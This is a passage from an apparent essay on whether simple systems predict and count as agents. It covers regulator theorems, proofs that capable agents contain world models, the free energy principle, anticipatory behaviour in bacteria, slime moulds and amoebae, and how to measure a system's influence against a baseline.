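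This proves much less than the title claims. Virgo and colleagues note that the proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. The "model" may also be trivial. Suppose somebody leaves the tap running in a bath with an overflow pipe. However much water the bather splashes out, the level returns to the height of the pipe. The tap is a perfect regulator by this standard, and its model of the bath is a single fixed response. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, that the rule could assign the same action to every state.

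*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that the theorem's notions of "model" and "goodness" are too loose. These complaints are understandable, since a room stuck at 45 degrees has zero entropy, just like one held at a comfortable temperature. The proof also assumes that the regulator has complete information about the system's present state, and no embedded agent has that about its world. The most serious problem for prediction is that a rule of this kind connects the present state to a response and need not contain anything about what happens next.

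### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues rescue the intuition by changing what "model" means. In their version a model is something that an observer attributes to a system, under strict rules. They start with two coupled machines that move in discrete steps. The first plays the part of the agent. It has internal states x, a function r that determines its action from its state, and a function u that determines its next state from the present one and the latest sensor reading s. The second machine is the environment. It has states y and a single function e, which takes the environment's state and the agent's action and returns a new state and a sensor reading. One step of the coupled system is then

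(y′, s) = e(y, r(x)) and x′ = u(x, s)

Take a thermostat with two states, heating and idle, in a room whose temperature is always a whole number of degrees. The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree per step while it is idle. The thermostat starts heating if the new reading is 19 or lower, goes idle if it is 21 or higher, and stays in its current state at 20.

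The observer next chooses a good set, meaning the combinations of agent and environment that count as success. Suppose these are the six combinations with the room between 19 and 21 degrees. Two of them lead out of the set: if the thermostat is heating at 21, the room reaches 22 a step later, and if it is idle at 19, the room drops to 18. The other four form a loop: heating at 19, heating at 20, idle at 21, idle at 20, then heating at 19 again. These four are a regulating set, which is a non-empty part of the good set that the two machines never leave once in it. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

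The observer can now read the thermostat's "beliefs" from the regulating set, where heating goes with 19 or 20 degrees and idle goes with 20 or 21. Whenever the thermostat is heating, the observer says that it "believes" the room is at 19 or 20. These beliefs have to change as a sensible person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and turns on the heating can infer that it will be at 20 or 21. If the reading is then 21, the person knows the temperature exactly, but the thermostat goes idle and "believes" only that the room is at 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues allow such forgetting and forbid only beliefs that rule out something the evidence leaves open.

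The good set supplies the thermostat's "goals" in the same way. Virgo and colleagues prove that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can credit it with beliefs that update consistently and according to which its goal is always met. The proof is short because requiring the machines never to leave the regulating set is the same as requiring the beliefs to update consistently. Unlike Conant and Ashby's result, this one covers every good regulator, including those that see only part of their environment and those that regulate their own bodies. But it assumes that nothing happens by chance, and how to extend it to random systems is not obvious.

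An account that covers every good regulator must allow for models that may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so however complicated its surroundings are, its "belief" is always just that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with every clue. Braitenberg vehicles lie somewhere in between. These are simple carts whose light sensors drive their motors directly, so that they seem to seek or avoid lamps. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes them as counterexamples to the claim that regulators contain models, because only the observer has the model. Virgo and colleagues would agree that the observer supplies the model, but they add that the patterns that make this interpretation possible are really there in the system. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, which would be needed to distinguish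 systems like detectives from systems like doorstops.

The theorem therefore establishes only the second grade of prediction. It also assumes, as Horibe and Suzuki point out, that the system is already a successful regulator, so it cannot explain how the system became one.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume a more competent agent and reach a stronger conclusion. Their world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state the world is in. Its policy takes a goal as an input, so we can give the agent different goals and compare what it does.

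A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A goal can also offer a choice between lists. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best chance any policy could have, where d is the failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and d is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

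Either-or goals reveal the model. Suppose we want to know whether a robot has learned how often a sticky door opens when pushed. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button now and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or press the right button now and then have it open more than r times. After pressing a button, the robot can only push the door, so its one decision is which button to press. If the door opens half the time, the chance of at most four openings is about 38 per cent, and of at most five about 62 per cent. A perfect agent will press the right button for every r up to 4 and the left button from 5 onwards. If the door opens eight times in ten, the agent will switch to the left button at 8. By varying r and watching the first move, we can work out the odds without seeing the robot touch the door.

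An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate of P will be off by some amount. Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the numerator is 0.5. At n = 10 the denominator is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 and the error is at most about 0.25, so the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75. At n = 100 the denominator is 89.1 and the error is at most about 0.075.

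Depth can make up for much unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (d = 0.9) on goals of depth 100 has an error bound of about 0.22, slightly lower than the far more reliable agent's bound at depth 10. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, the reliable agent's bound at depth 100 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the bound does not guarantee that the agent can distinguish the event from one that never happens.

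Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. Even so, the average error of the recovered model was low, and it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent's average performance stayed within 4 per cent of the best possible. This suggests that the result does not depend on the strict assumption, although a world of 20 fully visible states is a very easy test.

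Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate goals, which they must reach in the next step. Such an agent can act perfectly without revealing a model. If pushing opens a door more often than pulling, the agent needs only to push, so its policy is the same whether a push works 60 or 99 per cent of the time. The theorem proves that no procedure can put useful limits on the probabilities from such a policy. The agent may still have a model, but its competence is no evidence of one, which is why a thermostat's success counts for so little in deciding whether it predicts.

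*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes these assumptions, showing that good performance on average is enough, even for agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their world. It treats goals as bets. A single even bet reveals only whether the agent's behaviour favours an event or its opposite, but a series of bets against lotteries with known odds reveals how probable the event is. A similar argument applies to memory. If two histories look the same at present but call for opposite bets, an agent that treats them alike must do badly on at least one. An agent needs to model only what the tests cover, so testing a robot on goals about doors doesn't show what it knows about stairs.

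Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also covers random choice and hidden states. Even in a world where every state looks the same, an agent that does as well as possible at these goals must have the right odds built into its first choice. It can then reach a goal without being able to tell that it has done so. This odd result arises because the goals refer to the real states of the world. Cifuentes points out that if they refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can be perfect without knowing the world behind its observations. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a more limited model in such settings, which predicts observations, by repeatedly returning the agent to the same situation.

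None of this requires a complete model of the world, which an embedded agent could not have. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents which carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial models, covering the states and actions that matter to those intentions. The more serious practical limit is that most candidates for agency do not accept goals on request. An experimenter can train a rat to choose between two levers, but it is hard to see how to give the rat the goal "at most five openings in ten pushes", let alone a goal of depth 100.

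### From having a model to using one

Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would pass their test without ever comparing two actions. Whoever filled in the table must have had the knowledge to choose those moves, but the table only stores them.

To show that a system has reached the fourth grade, one has to test whether its predictions affect its behaviour. With an artificial neural network, researchers can train a second program, called a probe, to read a feature of the situation, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from the network's internal activity. They then alter that activity as if a piece had moved, and check whether the network's next move suits the altered board. If it does, the internal state helps produce the behaviour.

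Richens and colleagues worry that, with this method, the knowledge may be partly in the probe rather than the network. They also argue that expecting sensible behaviour after the alteration already assumes that the agent has a causal model, so the reasoning may be circular. This second worry seems serious only if a researcher takes the sensible response for granted. A researcher who tests for that response is not assuming it, because the network can fail the test.

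A further difficulty is that altering a board position shows only that the network represents its present situation, and the fourth grade requires more. To show that the network meets it, the experimenter would have to find the predicted result of a move the network is considering, change that prediction, and see the network choose a different move.

### Robots and governors that manage without

Many researchers doubt that intelligent behaviour needs any internal model. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that had no central map, only layers of simple behaviour connecting their sensors to their motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a higher one could steer it towards distant places. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991) Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look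 again doesn't need to remember or forecast.

The two theorems of Richens and colleagues suggest that Brooks was right about robots that deal only with what is in front of them. Such a robot resembles the agent with immediate goals, and it can do well without a model. But Brooks extended the idea to all intelligent behaviour, and the first theorem counts against that broader claim, because an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals has a model in its policy, whether or not anyone put it there. This objection doesn't affect his advice that engineers need not build an explicit model.

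The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case in 1995 with James Watt's eighteenth-century governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms sink and the valve opens. The governor does not go through the steps an engineer would program into a computer for the same job, which are to measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again.

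Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not even represent the engine's speed, because the two affect each other at the same time, and a pair of equations describes this better than saying that one stands for the other. He suggested that minds might work more like the governor than like the computer. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arms do represent the speed, because the valve responds to the speed only through them, which is why Watt put them there.

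Bechtel's reply is persuasive, but it does not make the governor a predictor. The arms carry information about the present speed. An observer can credit the governor with beliefs in the manner of Virgo and colleagues, just as with the thermostat, so it reaches the second grade, but nothing suggests that it reaches the third. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had already questioned in 1994 how far such examples extend. Some tasks require a creature to deal with things that are absent or may never exist, so there is nothing present for it to be coupled to. Choosing between two possible futures, as the fourth grade requires, is one of these tasks.

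Enactivists hold that cognition consists in an organism's activity in its surroundings, and many of them deny more generally that simple minds represent anything. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that correlation is not enough for content. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but they cannot be wrong about it. This is a good reason not to describe the first three grades as beliefs in any full sense. The argument is weaker against a system that forecasts the result of an action, checks the forecast against what happens and corrects itself, because such a system can at least get something wrong.

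*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a different objection. It accepts that every good regulator contains a model, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved, but holds that a model is enough for genuine agency only if it anticipates and belongs to a living, metabolising body. Anticipation separates the higher grades from the thermostat. Requiring a living body is a form of the strong reading of embeddedness, and someone who accepts this requirement can still use the same tests for prediction.

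### The free energy principle

Under Karl Friston's free energy principle, almost everything that lasts would count as predicting. The principle starts from the observation that anything that persists stays within a limited range of states. A fish stays in water, and a human body stays close to 37°C. If a model gives each sensation a probability, the "surprise" of a sensation is the negative logarithm of that probability. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of about one in a thousand has 10 bits. On this view, persisting means keeping surprise low over time.

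A creature usually cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is a quantity that it could calculate:

free energy = surprise + the gap between the creature's guess about the causes and the best possible guess

The gap is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. A creature can lower free energy by revising its guess or by changing its sensations. For example, a person who feels an unexpected chill can conclude that a window is open, or can stop the chill by closing the window. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both work by lowering free energy. For planning, it adds the "expected free energy" of each possible course of action, which is lower for actions that should lead to sensations the creature prefers or teach it something.

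A system that actually carried out these calculations would reach the fourth grade. But the general form of the principle implies only that a persisting system can be described as if it did, which is the second grade. Horibe and Suzuki make this point about simple feedback systems, which can be described as drawing inferences from a model that exists only in the observer's description. Much of the dispute about the principle comes from switching between the claim that a system does these calculations and the claim that it can be described as if it did.

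One well-known objection is that a creature which wanted only to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* discusses a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have some further purpose. The usual reply is that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that evolution and learning have given creatures prior beliefs, including an aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising to them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that expected free energy takes such preferences into account, and that a bat might be content in the dark.

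This reply succeeds, but it means that the creature "expects" to be fed in much the sense in which we would ordinarily say it wants to be. The principle also does not determine what any particular creature expects, so a theorist has to learn that by studying the creature. The reply also makes two of Axio's criteria overlap. If preferences are a kind of prediction, a system that satisfies the second criterion in this sense has already gone much of the way towards satisfying the third.

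The other objection is that the principle applies to far too much. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that the principle reduces the self-maintenance of living things to stability under disturbance, which pendulums also have. A pushed pendulum eventually returns to hanging straight down, the state in which one would most expect to find it. Nave thinks the theory's supporters must therefore either treat talk of goals as merely a useful way of speaking or accept what she calls "mathematically-motivated animism" and grant goals to pendulums.

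Supporters of the free energy principle can answer that systems differ in their models. A pendulum has no model of what would happen if it moved differently, and only a system with such a model can plan. This is a good answer, but it means that the ability to compare actions distinguishes an agent, and the principle alone does not imply that a system has this ability.

Nave would not accept the answer, because she thinks even real forecasting is not enough. Her example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the supply at a constant 400 kilovolts. It forecasts surges in demand and losses of wind and solar power, and can call up reserves in advance, for instance by having a power station in Snowdonia release water from a mountain reservoir. It also runs on electricity, so it depends on its own success. But if the power fails, its wires and transistors remain intact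 and can start again later, whereas a cell without energy falls apart for good. Nave concludes that the bacteria on her keyboard have purposes of their own and the control centre has none. If she is right, prediction cannot explain the difference, because the control centre forecasts much better than the bacteria do.

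## Do single-celled organisms meet the criteria?

*The Mechanics of Agency* counts single-celled organisms as agents. They satisfy the embeddedness criterion even on the strong reading. It is less clear whether anything inside a cell amounts to a prediction, but biologists have tested this in experiments.

### How a bacterium steers

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating several long filaments. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When one or more motors reverse, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. Although the cell cannot turn towards food, it tumbles less often while conditions are improving.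 Its runs towards food therefore last longer than its runs away, and over many runs it drifts towards the food.

In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria detect improvement by comparing the present with the recent past. They rapidly mixed *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, into a solution containing more of an attractive chemical. The new solution was the same everywhere, so no direction was better than any other, yet for a while the cells swam smoothly, as if up a gradient. A sudden fall in concentration made them tumble more.

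The memory is chemical. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then makes the motors reverse. When food molecules bind to the receptors, the enzyme slows down and tumbles become rarer. Meanwhile, other enzymes gradually add methyl groups to the receptors, which brings their activity back to normal although the food is still there. The number of methyl groups therefore lags a few seconds behind the concentration and serves as a record of it. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg measured the effect of brief chemical pulses in 1986, and found that the cell in effect calculates

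signal = average over the last second − average over the three seconds before

If the concentration was 10, 11 and 12 units in three successive seconds and 13 in the next, the signal is 13 − 11 = 2, and the cell tends to keep running. If the concentration then stays at 13, the signal falls to zero within a few seconds and the cell tumbles at its normal rate again, however rich its surroundings.

The signal carries information about the future, because a cell that has been swimming up a smooth gradient will probably find more food if it keeps going. But nothing in the cell represents the food ahead separately from the food it has just passed, and the cell doesn't compare possible directions, since a tumble points it almost at random. An observer can credit it with expecting the trend to continue, which puts it at the second of the four grades of prediction, with the thermostat. This way of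 following chemicals, called chemotaxis, is a reaction to a trend, and it works because trends in a pond or a gut usually last longer than a second.

### Preparing for a change that has not come yet

A more convincing sign of prediction would be a response that is useless or harmful now but useful for something that usually happens later. Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, looked for such a response in *E. coli*. When a mammal swallows the bacterium, its surroundings warm to 37°C at once, and the oxygen runs out later, as the bacterium travels down into the gut. A cell that shut down its oxygen-based metabolism when warmed would be ready for the loss of oxygen.

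They grew the bacteria in vessels with tightly controlled temperature and oxygen, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. Warming the cells from 25 to 37°C changed this activity in a similar way to removing oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39 between the two responses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The warmed cells turned down the genes for using oxygen even though their medium had plenty of it. The low-oxygen response correlated far less with the responses to ultraviolet light (−0.06) and osmotic stress (0.11), which suggests that the pattern is not a general reaction to shock.

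Evolution can quickly weaken the link between heat and respiration, which rules out a rigid chemical constraint. Tagkopoulos and colleagues reversed the natural order, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than a hundred generations, the bacteria were growing over 50 per cent faster in the warm, oxygen-rich phase. Sixteen minutes after warming, the evolved strain's response had a correlation of 0.19 with the low-oxygen response, compared with 0.53 in its ancestors. At 44 minutes, the correlation was 0.06 compared with 0.39. The experiment doesn't prove that life in the gut created the link, and Tagkopoulos and colleagues accept that some other pattern in the wild could have done so.

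The link also runs in the other direction, and removing oxygen switches on genes that protect against heat. But in the gut the warmth comes first, so a loss of oxygen does not predict heat. This looks more like an association between the two than a prediction of one from the other.

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that the sugar lactose partly switches on *E. coli*'s genes for digesting another sugar, maltose, but maltose doesn't switch on those for lactose. The bacteria usually meet lactose early in the gut and maltose further down. Mitchell's doctoral thesis on the same work, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), describes a test of whether this response helps them. He grew bacteria for three hours with or without lactose, moved equal numbers to a medium with a little maltose, and compared the populations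 two hours later. He added a trace of lactose to the control medium to match what the treated cells carried over. The cells exposed to lactose beforehand grew better on maltose, but earlier exposure to maltose gave no such advantage on lactose. Other sugars did not prepare the cells for maltose.

Mitchell found a similar pattern in yeast, which in winemaking goes through heat and then through damage from reactive forms of oxygen. He adjusted the first stress so that about half the cells survived it and the second so that only about 0.5 per cent did, and calculated

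protection = survival of both stresses in turn ÷ (survival of the first alone × survival of the second alone)

If the stresses acted independently, 0.25 per cent of the cells would survive both and the protection would be 1. If 5 per cent survived, the protection would be 20. Yeast survived better when the stresses came in the order typical of winemaking than in the reverse order. Mild heat protected the cells against oxidative damage, but osmotic stress did not.

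When bacteria spent months in the laboratory with lactose but no maltose afterwards, they evolved to stop preparing for maltose. This suggests that the preparation has a cost. Mitchell's simplest model shows when the cost is worth paying. Let p be the chance that the second change follows the first, B the benefit of being ready and C the cost of preparing. If a false alarm costs as much as a successful preparation, the average gain is

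p(B − C) − (1 − p)C = pB − C

so preparing pays when p is greater than C/B. If being ready is worth five times what it costs, the second change needs to follow only more than one time in five. No cell has to do this calculation, because natural selection favours the strains whose wiring happens to agree with it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggested that such preparation might be ubiquitous in biology, but later evidence is mixed. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports only two possible cases of anticipation among 203 pairs of growth conditions in another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*. The clearer case may only mean that the cell can't distinguish two similar foods. However, the low count is weaker evidence against the suggestion than it seems, because the search covered pairs of conditions in general rather than those known to follow one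 another in nature.

Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, started from a natural sequence. They predicted which genes each of seven nutrients should switch on or off, based on where along the intestine each nutrient is most abundant. They found 67 per cent of the expected anticipatory responses. Agreement was higher, at 83 per cent, for nutrients with similar distributions, where the cell has nothing to anticipate.

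The expected link was missing in one case. The sugar galactose comes before maltose, so it should switch on the maltose genes, but it switches them off. Rai and colleagues produced mutants with the expected link and found them 12 to 20 per cent less fit than the original strain, even when maltose arrived an hour after the galactose. This result makes it credible that the link is missing because it would reduce fitness. Without such measurements, the theory would be hard to refute, because one could take any link as evidence of anticipation and explain any missing link by assuming it would be harmful.

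### Slime moulds and amoebae that expect a rhythm

In all these experiments, evolution made or removed the link between cue and response over many generations. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei, seems to pick up a pattern within hours. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let slime moulds crawl along a narrow lane in warm, humid air, at about a centimetre an hour, and made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes at a time. The slime moulds slowed down each time. After three such spells an hour apart, the researchers kept the air warm and humid, but many of the slime moulds still slowed down when the fourth spell was due.

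The average speed of 43 slime moulds fell significantly when the next cold spell was due. A control group of 39 had not been through the earlier series of cold spells. In a larger set of trials with spells one hour apart, 30 per cent slowed down at one missed spell, 20 per cent at two and 10 per cent at three, while 40 per cent never did. Intervals from 30 to 90 minutes gave broadly similar results. Rhythms of this length are rare in nature, so slime moulds are unlikely to have evolved each one beforehand.

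Saigusa and colleagues explain the behaviour with a very simple model, in which the cell contains many chemical oscillators that run at different speeds. Each cold spell pushes them towards the slow part of their cycle. Oscillators with a period close to an hour get the push at the same point every time, so they synchronise and reach their slow phase together an hour after the last spell. They then drift out of sync because their speeds differ slightly, and the effect fades. The model also reproduces a later result from the experiments. Hours later, when the rhythm had disappeared, a single cold spell made some slime moulds slow down again an hour afterwards. This looks like recall, but Saigusa and colleagues leave open whether it is, and it occurred only with the one-hour rhythm, not at 40 or 80 minutes.

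If the model is right, the state of the oscillators carries information about when the next spell is due and causes the cell to slow down. That is more than a thermostat has. But the information is only about the weather, which the slime mould can't change, and nothing in the model compares the results of slowing down and crawling on.

In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) tried a similar experiment on a much faster cell. They gave each of 21 amoebae four flashes of blue light, which amoebae avoid, separated by 60 to 100 seconds of darkness, and measured how fast the fluid inside the cell was streaming. When the fifth flash was due but didn't come, the median speed was about 30 per cent lower than just before. The speed did not drop significantly at the next two missed flashes.

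Mueller and colleagues also report that 90.5 per cent of the cells "anticipated" the first missed flash, meaning that their lowest speed in that interval was more than 20 per cent below their median speed in the previous one. This figure overstates the effect, because a cell's lowest speed is nearly always below its median. Before any flash, 5 of the 21 cells passed the same test in one interval and 8 in another. Still, far too many cells slowed at the first missed flash for ordinary fluctuation to explain it. The finding that 28.6 per cent of the cells kept up the rhythm through all three missed flashes is much less certain.

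The people measuring the speeds knew which recordings they were looking at, and no group of cells was given only a single flash. Without such a group, the study can't rule out that the cells slow down a fixed time after any flash instead of tracking a rhythm, although the varied intervals make this less likely. The 1943 classification treated the amoeba as purposeful but unable to extrapolate. This study is some evidence that it can extrapolate in time, but not that it can predict the path of a moving target.

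### What a single cell can learn

Habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a repeated stimulus, is weak evidence of agency because very simple mechanisms can produce it. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, and Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) model it in *Physarum* in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. Researchers have disputed for over a century whether single cells are capable of more demanding forms of learning. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) review that history in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*.

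In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled pond organism, responds to repeated irritation. It may bend away, change how the tiny hairs around its mouth beat, contract, and finally let go of the surface it is attached to. Because the same stimulus comes to have a different effect, something inside the cell must have changed, and Jennings took care to rule out fatigue. Later researchers couldn't reproduce his results, but they had used a different species. A 2019 study of *S. roeseli* supported him. Jeremy Gunawardena co-wrote both that study and the review. *Stentor* therefore has more than a single fixed reflex, but a cell could work through a list of responses without predicting what any of them would achieve.

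Pavlovian conditioning comes closer to prediction, since the animal learns that one event signals another. In 1952 the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tested for it in *Paramecium*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. She repeatedly lowered a wire into the culture, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. After this training, more cells clung to the clean wire than before. The increase did not occur in untrained cells or in cells exposed only to a clean wire.

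Donald Jensen objected that the bacteria left around the wire had changed the water rather than the cells. Gelber replied that she stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Two other researchers then repeated her result, but found that it vanished if they stirred vigorously after the last trial. They concluded that the stirring had dispersed leftover food. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that stirring spread the bacteria everywhere and so taught the cells that the wire no longer signalled food. They conclude that Gelber did demonstrate conditioning. That seems too confident, because the result fits both explanations.

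A 1979 experiment trained *Paramecium* to avoid a vibration by pairing it with electric shocks. Gershman and colleagues note that the learning disappeared when the vibration and shocks came at unrelated times, as expected if the cells had learned to connect the two. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* cautions that the experiment did not exclude a general increase in sensitivity. It also argues that chemical reactions inside one cell could in principle do what a network of nerve cells does, so the lack of a brain is no reason to dismiss the evidence. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019) reports conditioning in another kind of single-celled organism.

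### Inherited and learned prediction

Yitzhak Pilpel, who led the work on lactose and maltose, compares his bacteria with Pavlov's dogs. In the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009), he explains that in microbes "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning", with a similar end result. But conditioning changes the individual dog, which stops salivating if it keeps hearing the bell without getting food. A bacterium that meets lactose without maltose goes on preparing for maltose all its life. Only its descendants stop, after many generations of mutation and selection, so any learning happened in the lineage rather than in the individual bacterium.

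Evolving a new link between a signal and a response can also take a long time. Mitchell exposed *E. coli* to maltose and then to heat every day for three months, hoping that the sugar would come to trigger protection against heat. The bacteria became more resistant to heat, but they did not evolve the link.

Axio's definition doesn't specify where a system's ability to predict must come from, which seems right. A chess program that never learns still works out where its moves lead, and an animal that inherits a fear of heights may judge a drop correctly the first time it sees one. An inherited model can therefore satisfy the criterion. Learning still matters as evidence, because an individual that revises its expectations when they fail must contain something that experience can correct. There is some evidence of this kind for the slime mould, but none in the bacterium's response to lactose.

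### Two verdicts on the cell

Some biologists think cells qualify as agents and that the reluctance to say so is a prejudice in favour of brains. In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) attribute some degree of agency and cognition to every level of biological organisation. They define a goal as a target position in a space of possible states, and competence as the ability to reach it from various starting points by reducing the error between the current state and the target. On their view, calling a system cognitive is a hypothesis about which methods work best on it, such as rewiring it, resetting its goals or training it with rewards.

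Hartl and colleagues' most striking example is a flatworm whose head degenerates when exposed to barium. The worm grows a new head that resists barium, although its ancestors probably never encountered the chemical in the wild. They argue that it has too little time to find the right genes by trial and error. But a flatworm has many cells and a nervous system, so the example is weak evidence about a cell living alone. Their definition of a goal also fits a thermostat, which brings a room to 20 degrees from any starting temperature.

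The opposing view goes back at least to the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained the movements of simple organisms as forced reactions to light, gravity and chemicals. Jensen argued similarly against Gelber, accusing her of applying ideas developed for animals to a cell that feeds blindly. The argument is strongest for *E. coli*, because biochemists can describe how the signal travels from receptor to motor without mentioning food or goals. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest, and that mutants unable to use galactose still swim towards it. A rat, by contrast, can stop working for a food that has since made it ill. *E. coli* has another receptor that responds to its energy supply, so its needs partly influence where it goes, but its attraction to galactose doesn't depend on benefiting from it.

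Defenders of cellular agency can rightly point out that chemistry explains how a warmed bacterium shuts down its respiration, but not why it does something so wasteful when oxygen is plentiful. Explaining why requires knowing that warming is usually followed by a drop in oxygen. Biologists therefore need to talk about functions, but this doesn't show that the bacterium has a goal, because natural selection explains the wasteful response without one.

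If agency is defined by self-maintenance, a swimming bacterium is an agent whether or not it predicts anything. On Axio's definition, the case for cells should be weaker than the post suggests, because none of these experiments shows a cell comparing the results of different actions and choosing between them, as the wording of the second criterion requires. A looser criterion could require only that a system act ahead of a change it has some built-in means of anticipating. The warmed bacterium would meet that criterion, but so would a central heating system with a timer that warms the house before the family wakes up.

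## How to measure a system's influence on outcomes

The warmed bacterium and the heating timer both change what happens next, whether or not they count as predicting it. Axio's third criterion requires this influence to be intentional, but one can measure it without knowing anything about the system's aims, by comparing the probabilities of outcomes with the system at work and without it.

### What to compare the system with

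An observer can record what happens when the system is at work. It is harder to establish the baseline, meaning what would happen without the system, because "without" can mean several things. Suppose a goalkeeper lets in 70 of every 100 penalties. There are at least three baselines to choose from:

| Baseline | Goals per 100 penalties (invented) | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in goal | 95 | The effect of having a keeper there at all |
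| The keeper stands still | 85 | The effect of the keeper's movements |
| The keeper dives left and right as often as usual, but blindfolded | 80 | The effect of fitting each dive to the kick |

The keeper's real performance is the same in each comparison, yet the difference it makes is 25, 15 or 10 goals in a hundred.

An empty goal is a poor baseline for finding agents, though it is the most obvious one, because any large object in the goal would also stop some shots. A passive keeper is a better baseline in this respect, but it isn't always clear what being passive means. A thermostat that stops working may leave the heating on or off, which leads to very different room temperatures. Random behaviour is also ambiguous, since it could mean diving at random, which would save a few shots, or contracting muscles at random, which would mostly make the keeper fall over.

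Removing a system can also change what other things do. If two pumps drain a mine and each speeds up when the other fails, removing one doesn't change the water level. By this baseline, neither pump has any influence, although the mine would flood if both were removed.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a baseline, which may be what one expects if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. A commenter on the post objects that finding the right baseline is the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and the baseline has to include that fact before anyone can measure what it takes to get one. This is a good objection. As with boundaries, the best response is probably to choose a baseline before measuring and state it with the result. *Bits per joule* recommends something similar for measures of control, because without an explicit "null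 policy", a system that only waits and watches can appear to control its surroundings.

### Counting the change in bits

Goals per hundred are enough when there are only two outcomes. With more than two, it helps to have a single number for how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and a common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let Q(x) be the probability of outcome x with the system at work, and P(x) its probability in the baseline. Then

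divergence = the sum, over all outcomes x, of Q(x) × log₂(Q(x) / P(x))

We calculate how many times more likely the system makes each outcome, take the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, and average the results, weighting each outcome by its probability when the system is operating. The result is in bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the system changes none of the probabilities.

Suppose a device forces a fair coin to land heads. The probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 1, which contributes 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. Tails never happens now, so it contributes nothing, and the total is 1 bit.
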